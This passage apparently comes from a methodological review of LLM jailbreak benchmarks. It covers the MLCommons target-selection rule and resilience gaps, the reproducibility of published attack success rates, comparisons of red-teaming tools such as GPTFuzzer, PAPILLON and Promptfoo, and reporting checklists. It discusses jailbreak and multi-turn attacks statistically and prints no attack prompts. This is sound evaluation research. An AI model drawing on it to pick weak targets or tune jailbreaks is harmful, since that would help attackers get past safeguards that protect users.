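L is about −0.5. On average, the attacks made the smaller models much less safe and had no net effect on the larger ones, so the 7.57 points don't describe either group.

If w is the share of Accessible models in a panel, and any added models behave like those already tested, the headline figure is:

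21w − 0.5(1 − w)

The average would be about 10 points with five models in each class, which was the rule's original target, and 13 with five Accessible models and three Large ones. If the ten selected models were split evenly, then both of the missing ones were Accessible, and a change in one company's catalogue lowered the headline figure by more than a quarter.

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, and MiniMax M2.7's was zero or higher. For the Large class to average −0.5, the three negative gaps must average about −2 or lower.

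Gaps this small may be noise. A baseline of 11% measured on 264 answers has a margin of error of nearly four points if the requests are treated as a sample, although using the same requests in both conditions should cancel some of the error. Maple and colleagues also suggest that a model may fail to understand a disguised request, or may recognise the disguise and refuse because of it, and that the judge may fail to decode a harmful answer. The results don't show which of these explanations apply, so a negative gap is weak evidence that a model is robust.

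Size may not explain the difference between the classes, because the models also differ in vendor and age. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, dates from 2024. Maple and colleagues call the difference preliminary because they tested so few systems.

### A target that helped build an attack

One of the rule's exclusions failed. Qwen2.5 7B helped generate the prompts for one attack and was one of the eight targets. Together AI serves a compressed version of the model under a slightly different name, and Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after running the tests. They kept both the model and the attack, and disclosed the problem.

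They also calculated how much the attack could have raised Qwen's unsafe rate. Call that rate R. The attack supplied about one eleventh of Qwen's attacked prompts. If its own success rate on Qwen was r, and the other ten attacks averaged R′, then:

R = r/11 + 10R′/11

Removing the attack would therefore lower Qwen's rate by:

R − R′ = (r − R)/10

Since r can't exceed 1, the fall is at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 30%, the fall would be at most 7 points. A 7-point fall would lower the average gap for the Accessible class by about 2 points and the overall figure by less than 1 point. Maple and colleagues report that it wouldn't change Qwen's grade.

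The bound covers only that one attack, but the researchers also used Qwen, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1 to compare settings for the attacks, and they kept the settings with the highest success rates. This could have made every attack slightly more effective against Qwen. Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1 are related to three other targets, and attacks often transfer within a model family. However, two of those targets, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had negative gaps, so there is no sign that the tuning hurt them much.

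For the next version, MLCommons plans to check candidate targets against a list of the models used in attacks and judging, comparing underlying weights instead of names.

### What a selection rule can and can't fix

A fixed rule makes cherry-picking harder because anyone with the dated catalogue and download counts can repeat the selection and ask why a model is missing. It also makes mistakes like the Qwen overlap easier to spot, since readers can check the panel against the published exclusion, which they couldn't do if the panel had been picked by hand.

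But whoever writes the rule still influences which models get in. The 31-billion boundary, the catalogue and the limit of one model per vendor all affect the selection, and other choices would have been just as easy to defend. If a developer tried several rules and published the one that gave the most flattering scores, the result would be biased even though the panel was reproducible. The protection against this bias is much stronger if the evaluator fixes the rule before seeing any scores.

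Picking the most popular models is also a poor way to get a representative panel. Download counts include automated systems and researchers fetching a familiar model for another experiment, and they leave out people who use a model through a hosting service. The benchmark gives each chosen model equal weight, so if the most popular model had a hundred times as many users as the fifth, the average wouldn't reflect what a typical user encounters. The vendor limit adds variety but makes the panel less representative of actual use, because a company with several popular models of similar size gets only one place.

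The absence of closed models matters more for many readers. The results provide no information about Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's commercial models, and including such models creates another selection problem. On the results page of its general safety benchmark, MLCommons lists three systems, including a preview of Grok 3, that met the inclusion requirements but don't appear in the results because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. If companies that expect poor grades are more likely to refuse, the remaining models will look safer than the market as a whole. No model was withheld from the jailbreak benchmark for these reasons.

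Mixing weak and strong targets in one average is the easiest problem to fix. Evaluators can report each class separately and, if they also want a single number, average the classes with fixed weights. Weighting the two MLCommons classes equally gives about 10 points whether three or five models remain in the smaller class, as long as the missing models are like the rest.

The same problem can create false differences between other groups. The technology company TELUS Digital found a gap of 7.7 percentage points between Chinese and Western models in its jailbreak tests. Almost all of the gap came from the larger number of small models in the Chinese sample.

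### From 19.8 points to 7.57

A reader who compared only the headline figures of the two MLCommons versions might conclude that open models had become much harder to jailbreak within a year. But almost everything about the test had changed:

| | Version 0.5, October 2025 | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | 39, chosen for ease of testing | 8, chosen by rule |
| Requests | 1,200 over 12 hazards | 264 over 11 hazards, filtered |
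| Unsafe before attack | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

The attacks and the judge also differed. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as an improvement in safety, and note that the 21 points for Accessible models are close to the earlier result.

The mix of sizes probably can't explain the whole difference. By the formula above, a panel would have to be about 94% Accessible models to reach 19.8 points. Goel and colleagues drew their panel from the 100 highest-ranked open models, which makes such an extreme mix unlikely, though their larger models may have been weaker than those of 2026. Part of the contrast comes from measuring the increase in points (19.8 versus 7.57). The two results are much closer in relative terms, because unsafe answers doubled under attack in the first version and rose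 by about two-thirds in the second.

The convenience panel's average was more stable because the panel had 39 models rather than eight. Removing a model with a gap of 40 points would lower that average by only half a point, while removing a model with a gap of 21 from the eight lowers theirs by almost two. A small panel chosen by a careful rule can easily give a less stable average than a large one chosen for convenience, although a larger panel doesn't correct for a bias towards models that are easy to run.

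Testing a few of the same models in both versions would have made the comparison more informative. If the gaps for those models had also fallen, the change in panel couldn't have been the only cause. Other organisations that update their panels could keep some old targets for this reason.

### Other panels in use

FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard tests four closed models, so it shares no targets with the MLCommons benchmark. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 worked on most requests in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, 18 did so against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none did against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 500 attacks assembled by experts, 385 did so against Grok 4.5, 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against the other two models.

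The random attacks average about 20 per model, which is roughly right for only one of the four models. FAR.AI instead reports each model separately and emphasises the weakest. An attacker who can choose any model will choose the one that is easiest to jailbreak, however strong the others are. For that threat, a panel needs to include the weak models that attackers could actually use, and an average over the panel is of little use.

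FAR.AI uses a narrower set of requests, covering only cyber attacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. FAR.AI argues that developers have worked hardest to protect these areas, so a model that fails here is probably weak elsewhere. Maple and colleagues object that this leaves out hazards that ordinary products face, such as hate and self-harm. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a model could rank differently on each.

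Some organisations avoid the sampling problem by testing far more models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is meant to cover each new frontier release. In December 2026 it showed results for 54 open and closed models on its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Readers can pick out the models they care about, but an average over the whole list would still change with each new release.

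Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index covering 56 models. It tests closed models through their developers' services, and open models on local machines without added safety filters. This reflects what a motivated attacker could do, since anyone running an open model can leave the filters off, but it means the index compares models with filters to models without them. The index gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The resilience gap has no such check, which makes its negative values harder to interpret.

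Even with a fixed choice of targets, results can depend heavily on whether the attack is a single prompt or a conversation. Cisco tried both on a panel of 15 models, including commercial ones. With conversations of several turns instead of single prompts, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 points on Amazon's Nova Lite. The MLCommons benchmark uses only single prompts, so it couldn't have revealed differences like these even with a perfectly representative panel.

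## Whether academic and vendor results can be repeated

A published selection rule lets other people assemble the same panel of targets. They may still get a different success rate, and what the difference means depends on how much of the original experiment they kept:

| Test | Kept from the original | What a different rate may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun the code | Code, settings, requests, judge and target | Chance, an unrecorded setting, or a hosted model that has changed |
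| Re-implement the method | Settings, requests, judge and target | The paper left something out, or the new code has a bug |
| Try new targets | The method | The attack doesn't carry over to those targets |

An attack's failure on new targets isn't evidence against the original figure. If an attack succeeded on 90% of requests against Vicuna and succeeds on 5% against a current model, both figures can be right. A failed rerun of the original experiment is more serious, because nothing was meant to change.

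A successful rerun doesn't prove the paper's conclusion, because it repeats any mistake in the design. Someone who reran the comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG might well get the same rates, but they would still be comparing 392 answers from Generation Exploitation with one from GCG.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

There is good evidence that many published attacks work roughly as described. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to re-implement 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. For each attack, they picked one result from the original paper's main table, preferring results on the most recent GPT model, and matched its target, settings and judge as closely as they could.

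The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but overshoots and shortfalls largely cancel in that average. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. Chance could explain the typical gap, since two runs of 50 independent requests, both with a true success rate of 80%, would differ by about 6 points on average.

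The procedure made close agreement more likely in two ways. First, the agents could consult the original code for 22 of the 30 attacks and worked from the paper alone for only eight, so the study mostly did not test whether papers contain enough detail. Second, when an attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, another agent looked for the fault and revised the code, and Fang and colleagues kept the revision if it scored at least as well. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it was not applied to attacks that scored too high. The revisions help explain why only two of the 30 attacks finished more than 10 points below the published rate.

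### Why MLCommons got different rates

When Maple and colleagues prepared attacks for the MLCommons benchmark, they tried each attack's documented configurations on about 15 development requests and three models. In some cases, they couldn't reproduce the published success rate.

They first blame differing definitions of success. Some papers count any answer that doesn't explicitly refuse, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. A long but useless answer to a request for a weapon design would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Papers that share a definition may still use different judges to apply it.

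The targets had changed too. Some of the attacks are several years old, and the models in the original papers may have been easier to break than newer ones. Attacks optimised against one model or family also don't always transfer well to others.

The original figures could still be right under these explanations, which also fit the results from Fang and colleagues, who kept each paper's own target and, where feasible, its judge, whereas Maple and colleagues changed both. Taken together, the two projects most likely mean that many published rates are about right for the set-up that produced them but are poor predictions for any other.

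Maple and colleagues don't say which attacks fell short, how many did, or by how much. With 15 requests, one success changes the rate on one model by nearly 7 percentage points, so some of the shortfalls could be due to chance. Outsiders can't check this, because MLCommons withholds the attack prompts, the code and the names of the attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on the test. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

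Even openly published results can't always be checked. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code. A reader may have all the attack prompts and still not know whether the rate counts requests or answers. Correcting the rate later usually requires a log of every answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

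Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* makes the same complaint. Promptfoo makes a red-teaming tool and picks attacks to implement from its database of more than 400 papers. Its staff regularly can't reproduce a reported success rate without reconstructing details that most papers don't disclose.

### A ranking that reversed

The developers of PAPILLON, a tool that writes new jailbreak templates for each request, reported that it beat GPTFuzzer on both success rate and number of queries. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026), presented at the Brazilian security conference SBSeg, found the opposite. The researchers ran PAPILLON, GPTFuzzer and AttnGCG, a variant of GCG, against Llama 3.1 8B on 18 HarmBench requests. They allowed 500 iterations per request and used LlamaGuard-3 as the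 final judge for all three tools.

| | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON | AttnGCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests broken | 15 of 18 (83%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| 95% interval | 61–94% | 9–45% | 1–26% |
| Running time | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min | 6 h 26 min |
| Queries to the target | 9,000 | 6,600 | not reported |
| Cost of outside models | $0.47 | $2.70 | none |

GPTFuzzer's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two tools were equally good, a gap as large as 15 to 4 would appear less than once in a thousand experiments. The gap between PAPILLON and AttnGCG could easily be due to chance.

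Martignago and colleagues give two main reasons for the reversal. They consider Llama 3.1 a more robust target than the models in the PAPILLON paper. They also point out that GPTFuzzer starts with 25 human-written templates, which may already work on Llama 3.1, while PAPILLON starts with none.

The first reason is doubtful. The PAPILLON paper's targets included Llama 2 7B, which PAIR never broke in JailbreakBench, whereas several tools broke Llama 3.1 8B on more than 90% of requests in tests by He and colleagues. The second is more plausible and could easily be tested by sending the 25 templates unchanged. If they worked on most of the 18 requests, GPTFuzzer's search would explain little of its success.

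The scoring also favoured GPTFuzzer. For each request, LlamaGuard-3 checked the answers that GPTFuzzer's own judge had flagged until it confirmed one, but it checked only one answer each from PAPILLON and AttnGCG. GPTFuzzer could therefore have more chances to score a success, even though all three tools had the same search budget of 500 iterations.

Judging by the query counts, PAPILLON probably lost at least one success because of this. It could have sent up to 9,000 queries (18 requests × 500) but sent 2,400 fewer. Martignago and colleagues attribute the difference to early stopping, since PAPILLON stops working on a request once its own judge reports a success. Each early stop saves at most 499 queries, so PAPILLON must have stopped early on at least five requests, but LlamaGuard-3 confirmed only four successes. The number of rejected successes could be higher. Martignago and colleagues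 have published the target's answers and the verdicts, which may let someone determine the number without another run.

The cost difference is easier to explain, because GPTFuzzer tries each new template on all 18 requests, while PAPILLON writes a template for one request at a time. PAPILLON's developers recommend a budget of 100 queries per request and report little benefit beyond that, so the larger budget probably raised its cost. GPTFuzzer would very likely still be cheaper with a budget of 100, but by less than the table shows.

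### Comparisons of red-teaming frameworks

*Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, a recent test by Orq, compares Orq's own Evaluatorq with Promptfoo and DeepTeam. Each framework used GPT-5.4 mini to generate its own attacks against GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium. Orq tested each model on its own, as an agent with a minimal system prompt, and as an agent with a hardened system prompt that told it what to refuse. The frameworks' built-in judges scored the answers, and then a panel of three other models rescored them by majority vote.

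DeepTeam ranked first according to the built-in judges and last according to the panel. On the same attacks, the built-in judges counted between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel did. The panel's success rates were:

| Framework | Agent with minimal prompt | Agent with hardened prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

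The frameworks' ranking also depends on which attacks each one used. In a broad run over several categories of vulnerability, Promptfoo's rate was 16.0% and DeepTeam's was 8.0%. When each ran its five strongest multi-turn attacks with the same panel, DeepTeam's rate rose to 15.8% and Promptfoo's fell to 13.9%.

DeepTeam's true rates may be higher than those reported, because GPT-5.4 mini's content filter stopped many of its attacks before they reached the target. Orq calls the reported rates lower bounds. DeepTeam also doesn't output the intermediate steps of an attack, so the panel could judge only the input and the final output. Orq's own product, Evaluatorq, was at a disadvantage too, because Orq switched off its ability to use knowledge of an agent's tools. Orq also selected the best-known techniques for the two rivals but couldn't do so for Evaluatorq.

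Orq says there is no clear overall winner and has published the data. It also estimates how much each of four factors affected the results, attributing 39% to the type of target, 17% to the framework, and the rest to the model and the category of vulnerability. The shares add up to about 100%, so they divide only the variation that the four factors explain. The 39% depends on Orq's decision to include a deliberately weak agent. With three well-protected targets, the framework would probably have had a larger share.

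*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024) is an earlier comparison by researchers at Fujitsu, which made none of the tools. They ran garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and two other scanners on four models. They labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand and found that the scanners' built-in judges misclassified up to 37% of attacks. Garak had the highest error rate, and PyRIT's judges were the most reliable. The researchers also rated garak's attacks the most effective, but they measured effectiveness with each scanner's own judge, so garak's lead may be partly due to its judge's errors.

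Their results are for tool versions from the second half of 2024 and don't include Promptfoo, while Orq's test doesn't include garak or PyRIT. The two studies therefore can't be combined to rank garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo.

Buyers can't look up the missing error rates either. A researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could test a model directly. More than half of those 18 used AI judges, but the researcher found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the judges were.

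Ownership is another reason to want independent tests. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to closing conditions, and would build the technology into its platform for AI agents. If the deal closes, a Promptfoo comparison of OpenAI's models with Google's would come from one of the competitors. OpenAI says it will keep developing the open-source version, which would at least let outsiders inspect and rerun the attacks.

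### How far identical runs can differ

If a tool succeeds on 32 of 50 requests (64%), the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 50% to 76%. Two such runs, each with 50 new requests, would differ by 15 points or more roughly one time in eight, even if the tool and the target stayed the same.

Rerunning the same 50 requests should produce less variation than testing new ones, because the requests don't differ between runs. If 20 of them always succeed, 24 succeed half the time and 6 never do, nearly all reruns will give between 27 and 37 successes. If 32 always succeed and the rest never do, every rerun will give exactly 32 successes, or 64%. A rerun on the same requests can therefore reveal a real discrepancy that would look like chance if the requests were new.

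Tools that learn during a run can vary more than these calculations suggest. The three identical 30-round ACEA runs mentioned earlier had success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. If every round independently had the average 13.3% chance of success, a given run would have no successes only 1.4% of the time, and at least one of three runs would have none about 4% of the time. The run with no successes could be chance, but ACEA's attacker also receives hints from earlier rounds, so one early success may lead to more. If so, the 90 rounds are closer to three observations than to 90, and an interval calculated from 90 independent rounds would be too narrow.

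The largest set of repeated runs here comes from a different kind of attack. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each try 100 times to break into a deliberately vulnerable server. The models exploited all three of its services in 85, 61, 56 and 25 of their 100 runs. Earlier studies of this kind typically used one to ten runs per model. In five runs, the model with the 56% success rate would have had about a 12% chance of succeeding at most once and about a 6% chance of succeeding every time, so a small study could have made it look nearly useless or perfect.

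Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is usually enough to detect a large difference, such as 75% against 35%, but a rate near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 18 points. Erdem recommends closer to 100 runs for medium-sized differences.

Not every jailbreak benchmark needs the recommended 30 complete repeats. If a tool handles each request separately, 100 requests already provide 100 largely separate results. Complete repeats matter most for tools that use results from earlier requests in later ones, as GPTFuzzer does with its templates. Thirty repeats of the PAPILLON test would cost only about $80 in outside model calls and take about a week on the same machine.

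### Hosted targets that change or disappear

More runs don't help if the target changes during the experiment. While Erdem was testing Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's service ran short of capacity, and 91 of 1,135 calls returned errors, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. Claude found the server's database weakness in 84% of the first 50 runs and 54% of the last 50. Erdem attributes the decline to the outage.

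Erdem's first draft counted these errors as safety refusals and reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, but a check of the full logs showed that none were refusals. In a jailbreak test, the same mistake would lower the measured success rate and make the target look safer than it is. The audit also found that Claude had run at a temperature of 1.0 and the other models at 0.3, because the code never sent Anthropic a temperature setting. Another researcher who followed the intended design, with all four models at 0.3, would unknowingly have run a different experiment.

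Providers can also update a model without telling users, and Erdem warns that this may make exact replication impossible. The effect of an update can be large, as it was for the two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier. Providers can also remove models, as Together AI did with two of the MLCommons targets when it changed its catalogue.

Sometimes the original researchers aren't sure which models they used. ACEA didn't record which model was the target in each run, so Shen and colleagues inferred the targets afterwards by matching run times to a log of model calls. They confirmed GPT-4o and Ministral 3B from several runs, but the evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B comes from one run each. They don't name the judge model because no run file recorded it. The results depended heavily on the target, so anyone repeating the Gemini or Gemma test has to trust that the run was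 matched to the right model.

Attacker models can become unavailable too. Martignago and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite prompts for PAPILLON, as its developers recommend. They tried the newer GPT-4o mini, but it refused much more often. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-3.5 Turbo, nobody could repeat the test exactly, even though the target's weights are freely available.

An evaluator can partly control for changes in hosted models by including one open model as a target and keeping a copy of its weights. If a tool's success rate later falls on a hosted target but not on the stored model, the tool probably still works and the hosted target has changed. If it falls on both, the evaluator should suspect the tool, the judge or the attacker model.

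### What a vendor's customer needs

Vendors can reply that most of their customers aren't trying to repeat a published rate. A bank with a customer-service chatbot wants to know whether that chatbot leaks account details and whether last month's fix worked. *garak* (2024) makes a similar argument, that security evaluation should aim at exploration and discovery instead of benchmarking. Orq, itself a vendor, goes further and says that a framework's success rate is meaningful only when compared with that framework's earlier results.

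The reply is convincing when a tool finds a specific failure, because if the bank's staff can reproduce a leak, they don't need a success rate as evidence of it. An academic benchmark wouldn't have tested the bank's system prompt, data or filters.

The comparison with earlier results is harder to defend because it works only if the tool stays the same. Vendors add attacks, replace attacker models and adjust judges, and customers change their settings. In Orq's test, DeepTeam's rate rose from 8.0% to 15.8% when Orq switched from the broad run to the five strongest multi-turn attacks. A customer who made that switch between two scans could conclude that an unchanged chatbot had become much less safe. To avoid this, customers can run the old and new configurations once on the same version of the chatbot.

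Small scans are also too noisy to track modest improvements. If 8 of 100 attacks succeed before a fix and 4 of 100 succeed after it, the rate has halved, but a change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Repeating the eight successful attacks several times each, before and after the fix, would better test whether the fix stopped them.

None of this supports a vendor's claim that its tool finds more weaknesses than rival tools. That claim is about the tools in general, and supporting it requires a controlled comparison.

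## What a report should state about its target

Outsiders can use a controlled comparison of tools only if they know exactly what the tools attacked. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed lists of what evaluators should report, but an evaluator could follow any one of these lists and still leave out facts about the target that change the result.

### The proposals

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations, mostly about the reasoning behind a comparison. Evaluators should define what they are measuring and choose quantities whose comparison would support their claim. They should check that complying with each request would count as a failure. They should report the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method, and correct for those errors where they differ much.

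A team could do all of this without reporting its target's temperature. The framework uses a symbol, φ, for the system prompt, temperature, decoding method and maximum answer length, which Chouldechova and colleagues drop when a study has only one configuration. That simplifies the algebra, but anyone comparing the study with another one still needs to know the configuration.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a "minimum record for reproduction", which lists what another researcher would need to repeat the test. For the target, it covers the versions of the model and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the numerical precision, the request format, the system prompt, the decoding settings, the random seeds, and whether the model reasons before answering. They also want evaluators to keep every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries. Erdem needed logs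 like these to discover that an early draft had counted server errors as refusals. The list is demanding, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to have everything on it for their own experiments.

In February 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* for buyers of testing services and automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide warns buyers about scores that come with no explanation of how the vendor calculated severity or how to reproduce the results. It also tells them to expect logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step. On a hosted model with random decoding, the same prompts may get different answers the next day, so a buyer who wants to know how often an attack works needs repeated runs as well as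 a log.

Two international specifications are in development. ISO/IEC registered TS 42119-7, on red teaming for all types of AI system, in April 2025, and its scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings. TS 42119-8 covers systems that take text and return text. ISO lists it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, meaning a newly registered project, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. In April 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed a standard with the same title. Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment* (2026) describes its aim as more comparable and reproducible evaluation. The published scopes include guidance on documentation but do not specify which facts about a target it will cover.

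The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) is national guidance on how to carry out red teaming, and it predates all the documents above.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the proposals on eleven facts about a target. MLCommons proposed no general checklist, so the last column shows what it published about the targets in its own benchmark. "In the framework" means that Chouldechova and colleagues include the item in their definitions but not in their four recommendations. The OWASP column is based on Help Net Security's summary.

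| Item | Chouldechova and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | OWASP | MLCommons paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and checkpoint | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Model names |
| Hosting provider and test dates | No | No | Not mentioned | Provider only |
| Numerical precision | No | Yes | Not mentioned | For one model |
| System prompt | In the framework | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Decoding settings | In the framework | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
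| Reasoning mode | No | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Tools the target can use | No | No | Yes, for agents | None used |
| Filters | No | No | Bypass rate | No |
| Unmodified-request rate | For best-of-K claims | Yes, with equal attempts | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Why the target was chosen | No | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Whether it helped develop the attack | In the framework | In part | Not mentioned | Yes |

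Nguyen and colleagues cover the model itself best, but they tested bare models, and their list suits that kind of test, with no entry for filters or for the tools an agent can use. In its guide, OWASP tells buyers to ask how often attacks get past a system's guardrails and how often an agent makes unsafe tool calls, but Help Net Security's account of the guide doesn't mention temperature or model version.

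Neither research group asks for the hosting provider or the dates of the test. A version number makes up for these omissions if the developer never alters a numbered version, but not if a host compresses the weights or a provider updates a model without changing its name.

The two groups also differ on how to report a judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues want error rates for each target, while Nguyen and colleagues want them broken down by attack or type of harm, where there are enough labels. Only error rates for each target would have exposed a judge that mistakes one model's safe answers for harmful ones. The Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage, described earlier, can't fill any of these gaps because they describe a tool's settings.

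### One target, fully described

Here is a complete entry for an invented target, a customer-service assistant at an energy company. An evaluator tested it with 200 requests and allowed up to 20 answers for each.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model and checkpoint | Larkspur 2 32B Chat, developer's release of 3 March 2026; the host calls it "Larkspur 2 Turbo" |
| Hosting provider and test dates | Northgate Cloud, 5–9 October 2026 |
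| Numerical precision | 8-bit, according to the host |
| System prompt | The company's live prompt, version 14; full text in the appendix |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 1,024 tokens, no fixed seed |
| Reasoning mode | Off |
| Tools | Account lookup, with 40 dummy accounts; refund tool disabled for the test |
| Filters | Host's input filter on, version not disclosed; no output filter |
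| Unmodified-request rate | 6 of 200 (3%) with one answer; 22 of 200 (11%) within 20 answers |
| Why chosen | Customers use this version; the evaluator chose it before running any tests |
| Role in developing the attack | None, but the tool's developers tuned it on Larkspur 1 8B |

Suppose the tool succeeds on 58 of the 200 requests, or 29%. The fair baseline is the 11% that succeed when the evaluator sends the unmodified request up to 20 times, so the tool adds 18 percentage points. Using the 3% that succeed with a single answer as the baseline would make the gain look like 26 points.

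Other entries limit what readers can conclude from the 29% rate. The developers tuned the red-teaming tool on a model from the target's family, and attacks often transfer well within a family, so the rate may be higher than it would be on an unrelated model of similar strength. The test also can't show whether an attacker could trigger a refund, because the evaluator had switched off the refund tool. If the rate drops to 15% next month, one of the first questions will be whether the filter changed, since its version is undisclosed.

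"Not disclosed" is a useful entry when the provider won't say whether the target had a filter, because a blank could also mean that there was no filter or that the evaluator didn't check. Safeguards can stop nearly all attacks, as they did for Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser, so a figure is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which case applies.

### Two pairs of results that only look comparable

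In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception succeeded on 30% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 32% against Vicuna 7B, according to the rubric judge. Both models received the same 50 requests with the same decoding settings, and each gave one answer per request. If one paper had reported only the first rate and another only the second, a reader would conclude that the attack works equally well on both models.

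The target's compliance rate on unmodified requests affects how an attack's successes should be read. With no attack, Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 requests and Vicuna with 12. All 15 of DeepInception's successes on Llama 2 were therefore requests that had failed without it. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 16 requests, which could include anywhere from none to all of the 12 that had worked without it. The attack may therefore have added as few as four successes, or as many as 16 while causing the 12 others to fail. Nguyen and colleagues ask evaluators to keep the result for each request because the totals are not enough to distinguish these cases.

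The second pair is the rewriting attack's success rates of 64% against Vicuna and 4% against Qwen3 8B. The requests and the judge were again the same, but in this attack the target also rewrites the prompts and decides whether its own answers are refusals. Each model faced prompts it had written itself, so the gap may not mean that Qwen3 is far more robust.

Part of the gap may therefore come from how each model rewrites. Keyword matching counted all 50 requests on Qwen3 as successes, but the rubric judge counted only two. Qwen3 may have rewritten harmful requests into harmless ones and then answered them, or it may have given vague answers to prompts that were still harmful. Having Vicuna write the prompts for both models would help distinguish these explanations. The two models also ran at different temperatures, 0.8 for Vicuna and 0.6 for Qwen3, but that probably matters much less.

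A careful reader can find all this in the paper's description of the rewriting method. But someone who copies the two rates into a model safety table would lose this information unless the table has a column for the target's role in the attack.

### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps back

Publishing enough for others to repeat a test can also help people misuse it. Maple and colleagues responded by dividing their evidence into two parts:

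| Public | Kept for authorised auditors and researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Average results for each hazard and attack category | Names of the attacks, the attack prompts and the code |
| The judge's rubric, stages and error rates | The judge's component models, prompts and thresholds |

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and weighed the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. For each hazard, it considered how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lack information or materials. It scrutinised weapons of mass harm especially closely because a lack of specialised knowledge stops most attackers. It doesn't expect ever to publish results for that hazard in more detail than an average over all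 the models.

For child sexual exploitation, by contrast, child-safety experts said that publishing results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, even though the content has no lawful purpose. MLCommons expects to publish these results in later versions, provided they include margins of error.

Version 1.0 can't meet that condition. Each model gave only 24 unmodified answers per hazard, so a measured unsafe rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 14 points from sampling alone. The judge labels each answer as violating or not violating, with no measure of confidence, and its error rate is above MLCommons's own target. These are good reasons to withhold the detailed results, but the judge's errors also affect the overall resilience gap that MLCommons publishes for each model. That gap is based on a larger sample, which reduces the sampling error but doesn't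 make the judge more accurate.

### The case for releasing more

Open release lets outsiders find mistakes that the original researchers missed. Chu and colleagues published all 160 of their "harmful" requests, and without that release Chouldechova and colleagues could not have shown that many were harmless. If the MLCommons attacks contained a similar fault, outsiders would have to rely on an authorised reviewer to notice it. The member organisation's review mentioned earlier is better than none, but less independent than an outsider's would be.

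The secrecy may also prevent less misuse than it seems to. MLCommons took all its attacks from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker can already find many of them. The 264 requests also come from a public practice set.

Maple and colleagues have two replies. The first is that a tested collection of attacks, each in the configuration that worked best in trials, would make misuse easier by saving an attacker a good deal of effort, even if every part were already public somewhere. Also, nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

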